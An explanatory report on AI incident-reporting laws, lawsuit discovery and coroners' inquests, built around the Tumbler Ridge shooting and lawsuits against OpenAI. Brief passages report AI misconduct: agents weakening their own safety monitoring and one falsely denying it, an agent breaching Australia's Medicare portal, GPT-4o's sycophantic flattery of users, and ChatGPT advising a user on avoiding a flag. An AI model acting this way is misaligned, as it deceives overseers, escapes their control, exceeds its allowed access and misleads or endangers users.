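The attack may have had too few victims to count as one kind of critical safety incident, harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attacker killed eight people, and counts of the injured range from about two dozen to 27. Even if every injury was serious, that makes at most 35 victims, or 36 including the attacker. A lawyer could argue, however, that the threshold of 50 applies to the risk rather than the result,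 so a plot that might have killed 60 people would still qualify if it killed eight.

That argument would not have helped, because the definition also requires the model to have been doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that talks to a person who then carries out a shooting is doing none of these, so the incident would not have met the definition even if the attacker had killed 100 people.

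The other kinds of incident fit no better. Nobody has suggested that a thief stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or that OpenAI lost control of the model. The closest match is a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring. Follman reported that ChatGPT advised the attacker on how to avoid another flag, which would be a serious failure. But helping a user avoid detection is different from the model itself deceiving OpenAI. The deception would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the test of 50 people would apply again.

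California has a faster rule for emergencies, but it would not have applied either. A developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule applies only once there is a critical safety incident, so it is not a general duty to warn about dangerous users. The law also did not yet exist in June 2025, when OpenAI banned the first account.

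Even with a lower number, these laws would fit Tumbler Ridge poorly, because they are about harm that an AI system causes or helps to cause. A provider can hold strong evidence that a user is dangerous even if its chatbot contributed nothing to the attack, just as a bank may hold a suspicious payment record without having financed the crime. A rule that applies only when the model contributed to the harm will miss many of the cases in which people later ask what the company knew. Leaving out Tumbler Ridge is consistent with the purpose of the Illinois law, which Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator behind it, described as confronting "the catastrophic risks associated with the systems", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

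Even if a report had been due, it might not have helped much. The sentence "On February 10, 2026, a user of ChatGPT killed eight people" would have largely met the requirement for a short and plain statement. OpenAI could have left out the flag, the review, the ban and the decision not to call the police.

### Europe's reporting rule and its uncertain start date

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* has a much lower threshold for harm. A single death is enough, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. The company must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that its system caused the death, and no later than 10 days after becoming aware of the incident. Other serious incidents must usually be reported within 15 days, but the limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports go to the market surveillance authority (the product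 safety regulator) in the country where the incident occurred.

A company may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later, which meets the need for speed better than California's optional amendment does. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the hospital case, an engineer who quietly patched the agent the next morning might destroy the best evidence of what went wrong in both April and June.

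Article 73 does not list what the complete report must contain or expressly require providers to disclose earlier warnings. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered a draft form for consultation. A proper investigation of the hospital death would be hard to complete without finding out what happened in April, but a duty to investigate does not by itself require the provider to hand over everything it finds.

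Article 73 has a start date of August 2, 2026, but it covers only providers of "high-risk" AI systems. In 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out what their providers must do. Those rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to a list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement covers three named sections of the Act, and Article 73 is in a different chapter, so read literally, Article 73 is already in force but the classification it depends on is not. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, takes the practical view that incident reporting begins on the two later dates. Under either reading, a company has little reason to expect to file an Article 73 report before December 2027.

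Even then, Article 73 will not cover most conversations with a general chatbot. The Act classifies systems largely by their intended use, so a chatbot does not become high-risk just because somebody tells it about a planned attack.

The European Union has redirected incident reports to its AI Office, part of the European Commission, when a high-risk system is built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The AI Office can inspect premises, copy records, ask staff for explanations and order a company to retain documents, a power that resembles the UK's data preservation notices. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information. An official could therefore ask the engineer directly about April. But the AI Office can use the information it collects this way only to check compliance with the Act, so a bereaved family could not count on seeing any of it.

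### The European code and near misses

A different part of the AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission published a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out how providers can meet this duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

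The code contains the most detailed list of what an AI incident report should include. An initial report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the events that led to it, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. After learning of its model's involvement, the company has two days to submit this report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health and certain other harms.

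The company can leave two further items until it knows more. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguard that failed. The other is any pattern that the company detected while monitoring the model after release and can reasonably connect to the incident. The code gives data on near misses as an example. The company updates its report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and files a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

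In the hospital case, this would cover the near miss recorded in the engineer's April note. It happened after release, on the same model, with the same kind of failure, so the company could hardly deny the connection. The final report might also have to explain which safeguard failed. It is less certain to include the manager's decision to keep selling the product. That decision is arguably part of the chain of events, but the code does not specifically require a company to report who considered an earlier warning and why they did not act on it.

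The code is less suited to signals about a user. Its monitoring is meant to reveal risks from the model, while a flag on one account mainly reveals something about the person. If the Tumbler Ridge attack had happened in a European town, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it accepted, or suspected with reasonable likelihood, that its model led directly or indirectly to the deaths. If OpenAI thought its chatbot had not contributed to the attack, it could conclude that no report was due. If it did report, its description of the chain of events might include the ban and the second account but might leave out the decision not to call the police, on the argument that an omission by staff is not something the model did.

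So the company makes the first judgement about cause, and it has an interest in the answer. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, but only if it hears about the incident some other way.

The table compares the five sets of rules.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Must it cover earlier signs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | Exempt from public-records law | No |
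| New York RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours in an emergency | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in an emergency | Exempt from public-records law | No, but the office could add a rule |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same definition | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours in an emergency | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority in an emergency | Exempt from public-records law | No |
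| EU Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for the gravest disruptions | National authority or the AI Office | Authorities must protect confidential information | Not expressly |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a signatory's most capable models | Two to 15 days, then updates and a final report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Authorities must protect confidential information | Yes, for connected patterns such as near misses |

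### Canada's bill would publish the policy

The Canadian government's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media and AI chatbots. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), a regulated chatbot service would have to submit a "digital safety plan" to the commission and publish it in readable form. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* describes these plans as transparency reports on how services have met their obligations, so they would cover past conduct as well as future measures.

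Each plan would include statistics on the notifications the provider had made to police, and its criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying them of content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm. Because of the words "if any", a provider without a referral threshold could apparently comply by stating that it had none. Eby had asked for a national threshold after Tumbler Ridge, but on Osler's account this part of the bill does not create one.

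This kind of disclosure covers a company's policy, not its decisions in particular cases. If the law had been in force in 2025, OpenAI's plan might have set out its test of credible and imminent planning and reported, say, 40 referrals to the Canadian police. Readers would have learned how strict the company meant to be, but not that its staff had looked at one particular account and decided against a referral. That decision would not have appeared in the statistics, which count only the users a company reports. After the shooting, the people of Tumbler Ridge would still have depended on a leak, a lawsuit or OpenAI's goodwill to learn about the decision.

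Publishing the policy would have shown when OpenAI loosened its threshold, though. Anyone could compare a series of published plans and see roughly when the wording changed. They could also check whether a company had followed its own test, if somebody later disclosed the facts of the case.

Under the bill, if a user announced a violent plan or expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. This might have interrupted some of the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, but it is a preventive measure, and people outside the company would not necessarily learn that it had been needed.

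In individual cases, the new commission could summon witnesses, demand records and hold hearings on whether a provider had complied. It could also give accredited researchers access to some of the data behind the plans. A provider that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or $10 million, whichever was greater. The commission might establish a good deal about what a company knew, if the case raised a question of compliance and the commission chose to pursue it.

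None of this is law yet. The government introduced the bill on June 10, 2026. In late August, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) page listed it at second reading in the House of Commons, when members debate a bill's general principle, and showed no activity. The bill would still have to get through committee, the remaining House votes, and the Senate.

### The doubts about GPT-4o

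OpenAI has sometimes disclosed more about its own systems than any of these laws would require. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot excessively agreeable. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and on May 2 it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

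According to that post, the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update before release. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers who tried it by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet the checks that decided whether a model was ready for release didn't include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

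This disclosure is unusually complete. It identifies a warning, shows that the decision-makers had it at the time, and gives their reason for going ahead. O'Leary's letter about Tumbler Ridge included no comparable account. The post appeared only a week after the release, which suggests that a company can explain a bad decision quickly when it wants to.

It was also an easier disclosure to make, because a fault in the product raised few privacy concerns and users had already noticed the problem. The post did not link the update to any particular death or injury. It also left out details an investigator would want, such as how many testers had doubts, exactly what they wrote, and who approved the release. Those details matter because overriding a concern that most testers shared would be much harder to defend than overriding one tester's vague remark after a successful trial.

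None of the American laws would have required this account, because a flattering chatbot is not by itself a critical safety incident. The European code might have required it, but only if the model had led to serious harm.

### Nineteen agents and a Medicare portal

OpenAI has also published cases in which its agents misbehaved. It had disclosed 19 by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Publishing near misses and minor failures is useful because other companies can look for the same faults before anyone gets hurt. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, so the count alone can't show how often agents misbehave.

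A case from May could be a warning of one in June if both had the same cause, as in the invented hospital case. To judge whether OpenAI missed a pattern, an outsider would need to know when staff discovered each case, whether they connected it with any previous one, and what they changed as a result. Publishing the cases months later helps people learn from a pattern, but it is too late for anyone outside the company to act on the first case before the second happens.

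Four days after the Fortune article, OpenAI described two more recent cases. ABC News reported, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that the agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. OpenAI deserves credit for admitting this, since companies usually prefer to wait until they can announce a cause and a remedy along with the problem.

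These two cases come closer than Tumbler Ridge to California's definition of a critical safety incident, which can include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. Whether they qualify depends on whether the false denial was part of an attempt to subvert the monitoring and whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If OpenAI decided that they did qualify and filed a report, that report would be exempt from public-records requests, so most people can expect to read only the public account.

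In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in November, in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

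A breach with minor effects would probably fall outside California's definition. The state counts a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent as catastrophic behaviour only when it puts more than 50 people or $1 billion of property at risk, and a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The European code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. An Australian official would find that limit more useful than California's, although a company could argue that a breach with minor effects isn't "serious".

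The three-month gap could reflect poor monitoring, if OpenAI discovered the breach in September and told the government at once, or slow disclosure, if it discovered the breach in June. A rule that measures delay only from the date of discovery would miss the poor monitoring, so a report should give both the date of the breach and the date someone at the company first noticed it.

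## What can lawsuits force a provider to reveal?

A provider that files an incident report in California can leave out everything its staff noticed before the harm. But someone who sues the provider in an American court can demand its case notes and emails and question the people who wrote them. This stage, called *discovery*, comes before any trial. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs and other bereaved families are suing OpenAI, but most of what their suits have revealed so far concerns conversations between users and ChatGPT. Records of how OpenAI's staff reached their decisions are not yet public.

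### How discovery works

In the invented warehouse case, a reviewer thought a worker might be dangerous, but a manager decided not to call the police. The worker then attacked a supervisor. Suppose the supervisor sues the company in federal court.

Once a provider can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep the records that bear on the dispute, even if nobody has filed suit yet and its systems would normally delete them. If it carelessly loses some of them, the judge can take steps to make up for the loss. The judge can also tell the jury to assume that the lost records would have hurt the provider, but only after finding that the provider meant to keep them from the other side.

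The supervisor's lawyers then send written requests for documents. They can ask for anything relevant to a claim or defence if the burden is proportionate to the case, although the company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. They would want the flag and its timestamp, the case note, the messages between the reviewer and the manager, and the referral threshold in force that week. They can also question both employees under oath. If the manager never wrote down her reasons, her testimony may be the only way to learn them.

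Discovery can reach far beyond one user's account. In a copyright suit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation ‘Unprecedented’ Privacy Violation*. A later order required the company to hand over 20 million conversation logs with identifying details removed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025). The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs might cite that later order if they asked for data on the other accounts OpenAI flagged for violence in 2025.

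OpenAI objected on privacy grounds to handing over the logs. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, responded in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that companies that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. But a provider that kept fewer conversations would also have less to disclose after a death. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI in July 2026, accusing it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their material. The accusation is unproven, but plaintiffs in other cases have good reason to ask early what search tools a provider has.

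Most of what a company hands over stays private. The judge usually signs a *protective order*, which lets the lawyers use confidential documents in the case but not show them to reporters. The public normally gets a chance to see a document only when someone files it with the court, and a party that wants the filing *sealed*, or closed to the public, has to persuade the judge. In the copyright case, OpenAI failed in July 2025 to persuade Judge Wang to seal details it called highly sensitive, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Shield ‘Sensitive’ Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025).

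Most civil cases settle before trial, and a settlement can require the plaintiff to keep quiet and return the company's documents. The Tumbler Ridge claims could have ended this way. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation. A mediated settlement might have paid the victims sooner but left the public with fewer documents.

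### The December order on the Tumbler Ridge chats

OpenAI had earlier refused to give British Columbia the complete logs. By December the province had attached them to its complaint, but the public couldn't read them because OpenAI wanted them sealed.

On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court in San Francisco rejected most of OpenAI's request. Her order covered the plaintiffs' amended complaints and their briefs opposing a move to the Canadian courts, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI and Altman had to show specific, compelling reasons for secrecy that outweighed the public's customary access to court records. Corley found all three of their reasons insufficient.

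OpenAI pointed to the police investigation of the shooting. Publicity can harm an investigation, but neither the RCMP nor any public body in British Columbia had asked the court to seal the material. The province, itself a plaintiff, wanted the material open to the public.

The company also relied on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that restricts when certain companies may disclose the contents of users' electronic communications. Corley found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that OpenAI was unable to consent to disclosure. The Act allows either the sender or the intended recipient of a message to consent. Someone who types to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, which would make OpenAI the recipient, whereas an email company only carries messages between other people.

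Whether the Act covers chatbots matters well beyond Tumbler Ridge, because US courts have generally found no exception in it for civil subpoenas. If it did cover them, a provider could cite it when refusing to give a bereaved family another person's conversations. Corley left the question open for other cases, ruling only that OpenAI had failed to prove that the Act applied.

She gave even less weight to British Columbia's privacy law. According to The Canadian Press, the ruling said OpenAI had made only a "vague reference" to it. The sealing motions had been pending for more than a month, and no person or public body in the province had claimed a privacy interest. That is good evidence that the government did not want secrecy, but weaker evidence of what private people whom the attacker may have mentioned wanted, since they might not have known that a judge in California was considering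 the matter.

Corley called the blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already made many of the conversations public. Follman's unnamed sources thus also helped open the court file. Providers therefore have a reason to disclose carefully chosen material early, before a leak makes it harder to keep the rest confidential.

The judge allowed the parties to redact specific guidance on making explosives or other weapons, and references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She refused the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue in the case is how ChatGPT responded to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

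The plaintiffs' amended complaints, which quote the conversations, became public on December 8. One comes from Mark Stacey, whose wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was the educational assistant killed at the school. The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026) reports his allegation that, at the user's request, ChatGPT repeatedly wrote violent stories featuring the user. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint.

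This release did not include the complete logs. Corley gave the two sides seven days to discuss them and 14 days to file a motion on what should stay sealed. Until she rules, readers can see the passages the plaintiffs chose but can't check them against the rest of the conversations.

### Does OpenAI owe a therapist's duty to warn?

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits. It filed its motion weeks before the sealing order, and a less redacted version became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A judge considering a motion to dismiss generally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. OpenAI could therefore win without revealing who decided against calling the police.

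The company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient makes a serious threat against an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

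The court began with the ordinary rule that people have no duty to control someone else's conduct or to warn those endangered by it. It made an exception for a defendant who has a special relationship with the dangerous person, as a therapist has with a patient. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning the victim or calling the police. California later limited therapists' liability by statute to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

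OpenAI's best argument is probably that there was no identifiable victim. In its motion, OpenAI states that none of the attacker's messages to ChatGPT mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. Stacey's complaint alleges that the attacker told the chatbot about a plan to attack a different public place. OpenAI could hardly have warned the victims, but a threat that doesn't identify a victim can still be specific enough for the police to visit the person who made it.

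The comparison with a therapist is harder to judge. A therapist has professional training and gets to know a limited number of patients, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and sees only what they type. A broad duty might lead it to report many harmless people. But OpenAI's staff had reviewed this user's account and considered it serious enough to ban.

Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result in *Tarasoff* but not all of its reasoning, doubted that psychiatrists could reliably predict violence. He would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted it. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs similarly allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible. If that is true, the plaintiffs have a good answer to Mosk's worry, but they would still have to persuade the court that a chatbot company has a special relationship with its users.

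Bot Mutiny found no reply from the plaintiffs among the documents it reviewed on December 7, but their existing complaints contain arguments that depend less on *Tarasoff*. The victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attacker. If ChatGPT itself made the attack more likely, OpenAI can't rely so easily on the rule that protects bystanders, because companies must take reasonable care in their own actions. In a passage Weichel quotes, the province argues that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe and, by staying silent, "assumed the risk of anything that transpired".

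OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a Florida suit over the Florida State University shooting and says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI can argue this more easily in Florida because it found the gunman's account only after the attack.

### What 1,800 refusals show

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's motion also gives new figures about the conversations. By the company's count, ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs had claimed that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI responds that she disliked the newer version, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then reduced her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%.

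These figures are good evidence that the chatbot often refused requests, but they do not show how many harmful requests it granted, and a few harmful answers could matter more than a thousand refusals. The total also makes the company's failure to notice the second account look worse, because a provider could easily count refusals for each user, and an unusually high count would be a reason to review the account. Some of the refusals may have come before the ban or had nothing to do with violence, so a breakdown by date and subject would help. If the attacker did switch to another company's chatbot, that company may have records of warning signs too.

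OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. According to The Canadian Press, Stacey's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told the user it was "not turning you in". OpenAI says in its motion that the complete record of the quoted conversation shows that the chatbot refused to engage and implored her "to get help immediately". A long conversation could contain both replies. OpenAI is right that people need the context to judge them, but its argument is odd because it fought to keep the conversations sealed.

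### Raine and Adams

Families in other cases have had very different access to the chats. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone, so they could quote them at length when they sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%.

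If those counts are correct, software could recognise the danger many times, but the counts don't show that anyone at OpenAI read the messages. Discovery could establish when the systems produced the scores, whether a score of 90% was supposed to trigger anything, and whether an employee ever saw one.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused his death, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts years before he began using it. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read the full history. The family's count of flags and the company's count of referrals to help may both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend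 a crisis line in one conversation and respond badly in another.

Suzanne Adams's estate had less evidence than the Raines, who could search their son's chat history for the worst exchanges. In August 2025, Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut. The estate sued OpenAI in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. It could quote only the conversations he had posted online, and it said OpenAI had refused to hand over the complete logs.

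Soelberg's own estate then brought a separate federal suit. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss it because it largely mirrored the state case (Kang, 2026, *OpenAI Wants 'Parallel' ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Suit Tossed*). In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg declined to dismiss or pause the suit, ruling that the state case would not resolve all the claims (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Soelberg's estate may be better placed to obtain the logs than his mother's, because it represents the account holder and may be able to consent to their disclosure.

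These cases have not settled whether OpenAI is liable. By December 1, 2026, 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company were in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines and Adams's estate sued, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* says the families are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

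### Why lawyers advise silence

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. For example, if a shop repairs a broken step the day after a customer falls, her lawyer cannot present the repair as proof that the step was dangerous. The rule exists partly so that companies won't put off repairs for fear of a lawsuit. Plaintiffs may be able to use the repair for another purpose, such as responding to the shop's claim that no repair was possible.

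Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm, so the unknown date of OpenAI's new referral threshold matters in court as well. If OpenAI adopted the threshold after the shooting, the rule would normally stop the plaintiffs from using it to prove that the old one was negligent. If OpenAI adopted it before the shooting, for example in December 2025, the rule would not apply, and the plaintiffs could ask in front of a jury why nobody had gone back to the banned account.

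Rule 407 also limits only what plaintiffs can use as evidence, so in discovery they can still obtain documents about a later change. California's state courts have a similar rule, but it doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, which don't require proof of negligence. The Raines have made such a claim, so their lawyers may be able to tell a jury about safeguards OpenAI added after their son died.

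Internal reviews have even less protection. Suppose the provider in the warehouse case asks a senior investigator to write a frank account, and she concludes, "We should have called the police." Many US courts hold that Rule 407 covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it. The supervisor's lawyer could demand her report and could probably use it against the company. Some courts have recognised a privilege for candid self-criticism, but most have rejected it or kept it narrow, and the federal appeals court that covers California has not adopted it.

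The company would be safer if its lawyers commissioned the review to give legal advice. Their communications would then normally be privileged, although the underlying facts would not. The company could lose that privilege by sharing the review with a regulator or a family. A careful lawyer will therefore tell the investigator to write nothing until he has taken charge, and will later advise the company not to publish her findings. This is sensible advice for the company, but it prevents other providers from learning from the mistake.

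Apologies carry a similar risk. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents plaintiffs from using an apology as evidence of fault, even if it admits fault. The US federal rules have no general equivalent, so Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge may be safer for OpenAI in a Vancouver court than in a San Francisco one.

### What lawsuits do well and badly

A lawsuit is the best way for a private person to find out who made a decision and why. When speaking to a reporter, Jason Kwon could choose which parts of the Tumbler Ridge allegations to deny. Under oath, he would have to answer the questions he was asked, and a lawyer could compare his answers with the emails.

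How much the plaintiffs learn may depend on where the case is heard. OpenAI argues that the witnesses and records are in British Columbia and that a court there could compel evidence more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument is reasonable for evidence about the local police, the school and the attacker's medical care. But Sharma says the decision not to report the account was made in the United States. In British Columbia, plaintiffs can normally question only one representative of a company before trial, whereas the US federal rules allow ten depositions without special permission. Moving the case to Canada might therefore help the plaintiffs learn about the attacker but limit what they can learn about OpenAI.

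Lawsuits are also slow. Ten months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the two sides are still arguing about whether OpenAI had a duty to warn and which country's courts should decide. If a case concerns a fault in the chatbot itself, other users may be exposed to it during the lawsuit. Each side also looks for evidence that helps it win, so even a detailed record may leave out how often the same referral threshold worked well.

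People also need to know enough to bring a lawsuit. Without The Wall Street Journal's report in February, the Tumbler Ridge families might never have learned that a company in San Francisco had reviewed the attacker's conversations.

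## What can a coroner's inquest find out?

Coroners must look into certain deaths whether or not anyone complains, so an inquest, unlike a lawsuit, needs no plaintiff. In England and Wales these include deaths that seem violent or unnatural and deaths from an unknown cause. One English coroner obtained tens of thousands of pages from Meta, the owner of Instagram, after a 14-year-old girl died. But inquests are better at establishing what a person saw and wrote online than what a company's staff knew about it. In British Columbia, the chief coroner says he can't compel OpenAI to take part in the inquest into the Tumbler Ridge deaths.

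### Four questions, none of them about blame

An inquest in England and Wales has to establish who died, when, where and how. "How" usually means "by what means", which is narrower than "why". Human rights law widens the question to the circumstances of the death when the state may have failed to protect someone's life. An AI provider is a private company, so its failings alone would not normally widen the question. In either case, the conclusion must not appear to decide civil liability or the criminal liability of a named person.

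Suppose the supervisor in the invented warehouse case had died. The coroner could hear about the reviewer's case note and the manager's decision. If the coroner considered them part of how the supervisor died, the coroner could mention them in the conclusion in neutral words, but could not call the manager negligent there. If prosecutors charged the worker with murder, the coroner would normally suspend the inquest and might never resume it. An inquest is therefore most useful after a suicide, or after an attack whose perpetrator is dead.

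Families often hope for more than an inquest is meant to provide. The High Court discussed this gap in 2025 when it refused a bereaved brother's request for a fresh inquest, according to Inner Temple Library's *Morrow v HM Assistant Coroner for Merseyside (Sefton, Knowsley & St Helens)* (2025). The gap is widest when the same facts could also support a lawsuit or a prosecution.

After a suicide, though, the coroner has some room to ask why. Doughty Street Chambers (2026), a group of London barristers, points to a 2023 Court of Appeal decision that lets a coroner examine what made a person's mental health worse and then decide whether it helped cause the death. Months of conversation with a chatbot could clearly be relevant.

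### How a coroner demands evidence

Schedule 5 to the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 lets a coroner in England and Wales send a written notice requiring a person or organisation to produce documents, make a statement or attend to give evidence. The family can suggest what to ask for and can question witnesses at the hearing, but the coroner decides what is relevant. Plaintiffs in an American lawsuit, by contrast, can draft their own demands for evidence.

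The notice cannot require anything that a civil court could not, so a company can still withhold confidential advice from its lawyers. Deliberately hiding or altering evidence is a crime. The coroner can also fine a company up to £1,000 for ignoring a notice without a reasonable excuse, but that is a trivial sum for a large technology company. Enforcement is even harder if the company keeps its records and staff abroad.

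### Reports to prevent future deaths

A coroner who learns of something that could cause more deaths must report it to whoever has the power to act. This "report to prevent future deaths" can cover a problem whether or not it caused the death under investigation. In the warehouse case, a coroner who doubted that a call to the police would have saved the supervisor could still write to the company about its referral threshold.

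The recipient has 56 days to reply, unless the coroner allows longer. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or will do, with a timetable, or explain why it proposes no action. The coroner can't force the recipient to act, and there is no penalty for not replying. The main pressure is publicity. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (2026) presumes that reports and replies will be public. The Chief Coroner, who leads the coroners of England and Wales, also regularly publishes the names of recipients who don't reply.

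The same policy usually removes the names of everyone but the person who died. If a coroner criticised a manager's decision not to call the police, the published report would probably omit the manager's name, although reporters at the hearing might have heard it. The policy also removes little-known details that could help someone cause a death, which would be a sensible precaution when publishing chatbot transcripts too.

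### Molly Russell and the 36,000 pages

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north London, died in November 2017. Senior Coroner Andrew Walker opened an investigation the day she died but did not conclude the inquest until September 30, 2022, largely because it took so long to find out what she had seen online.

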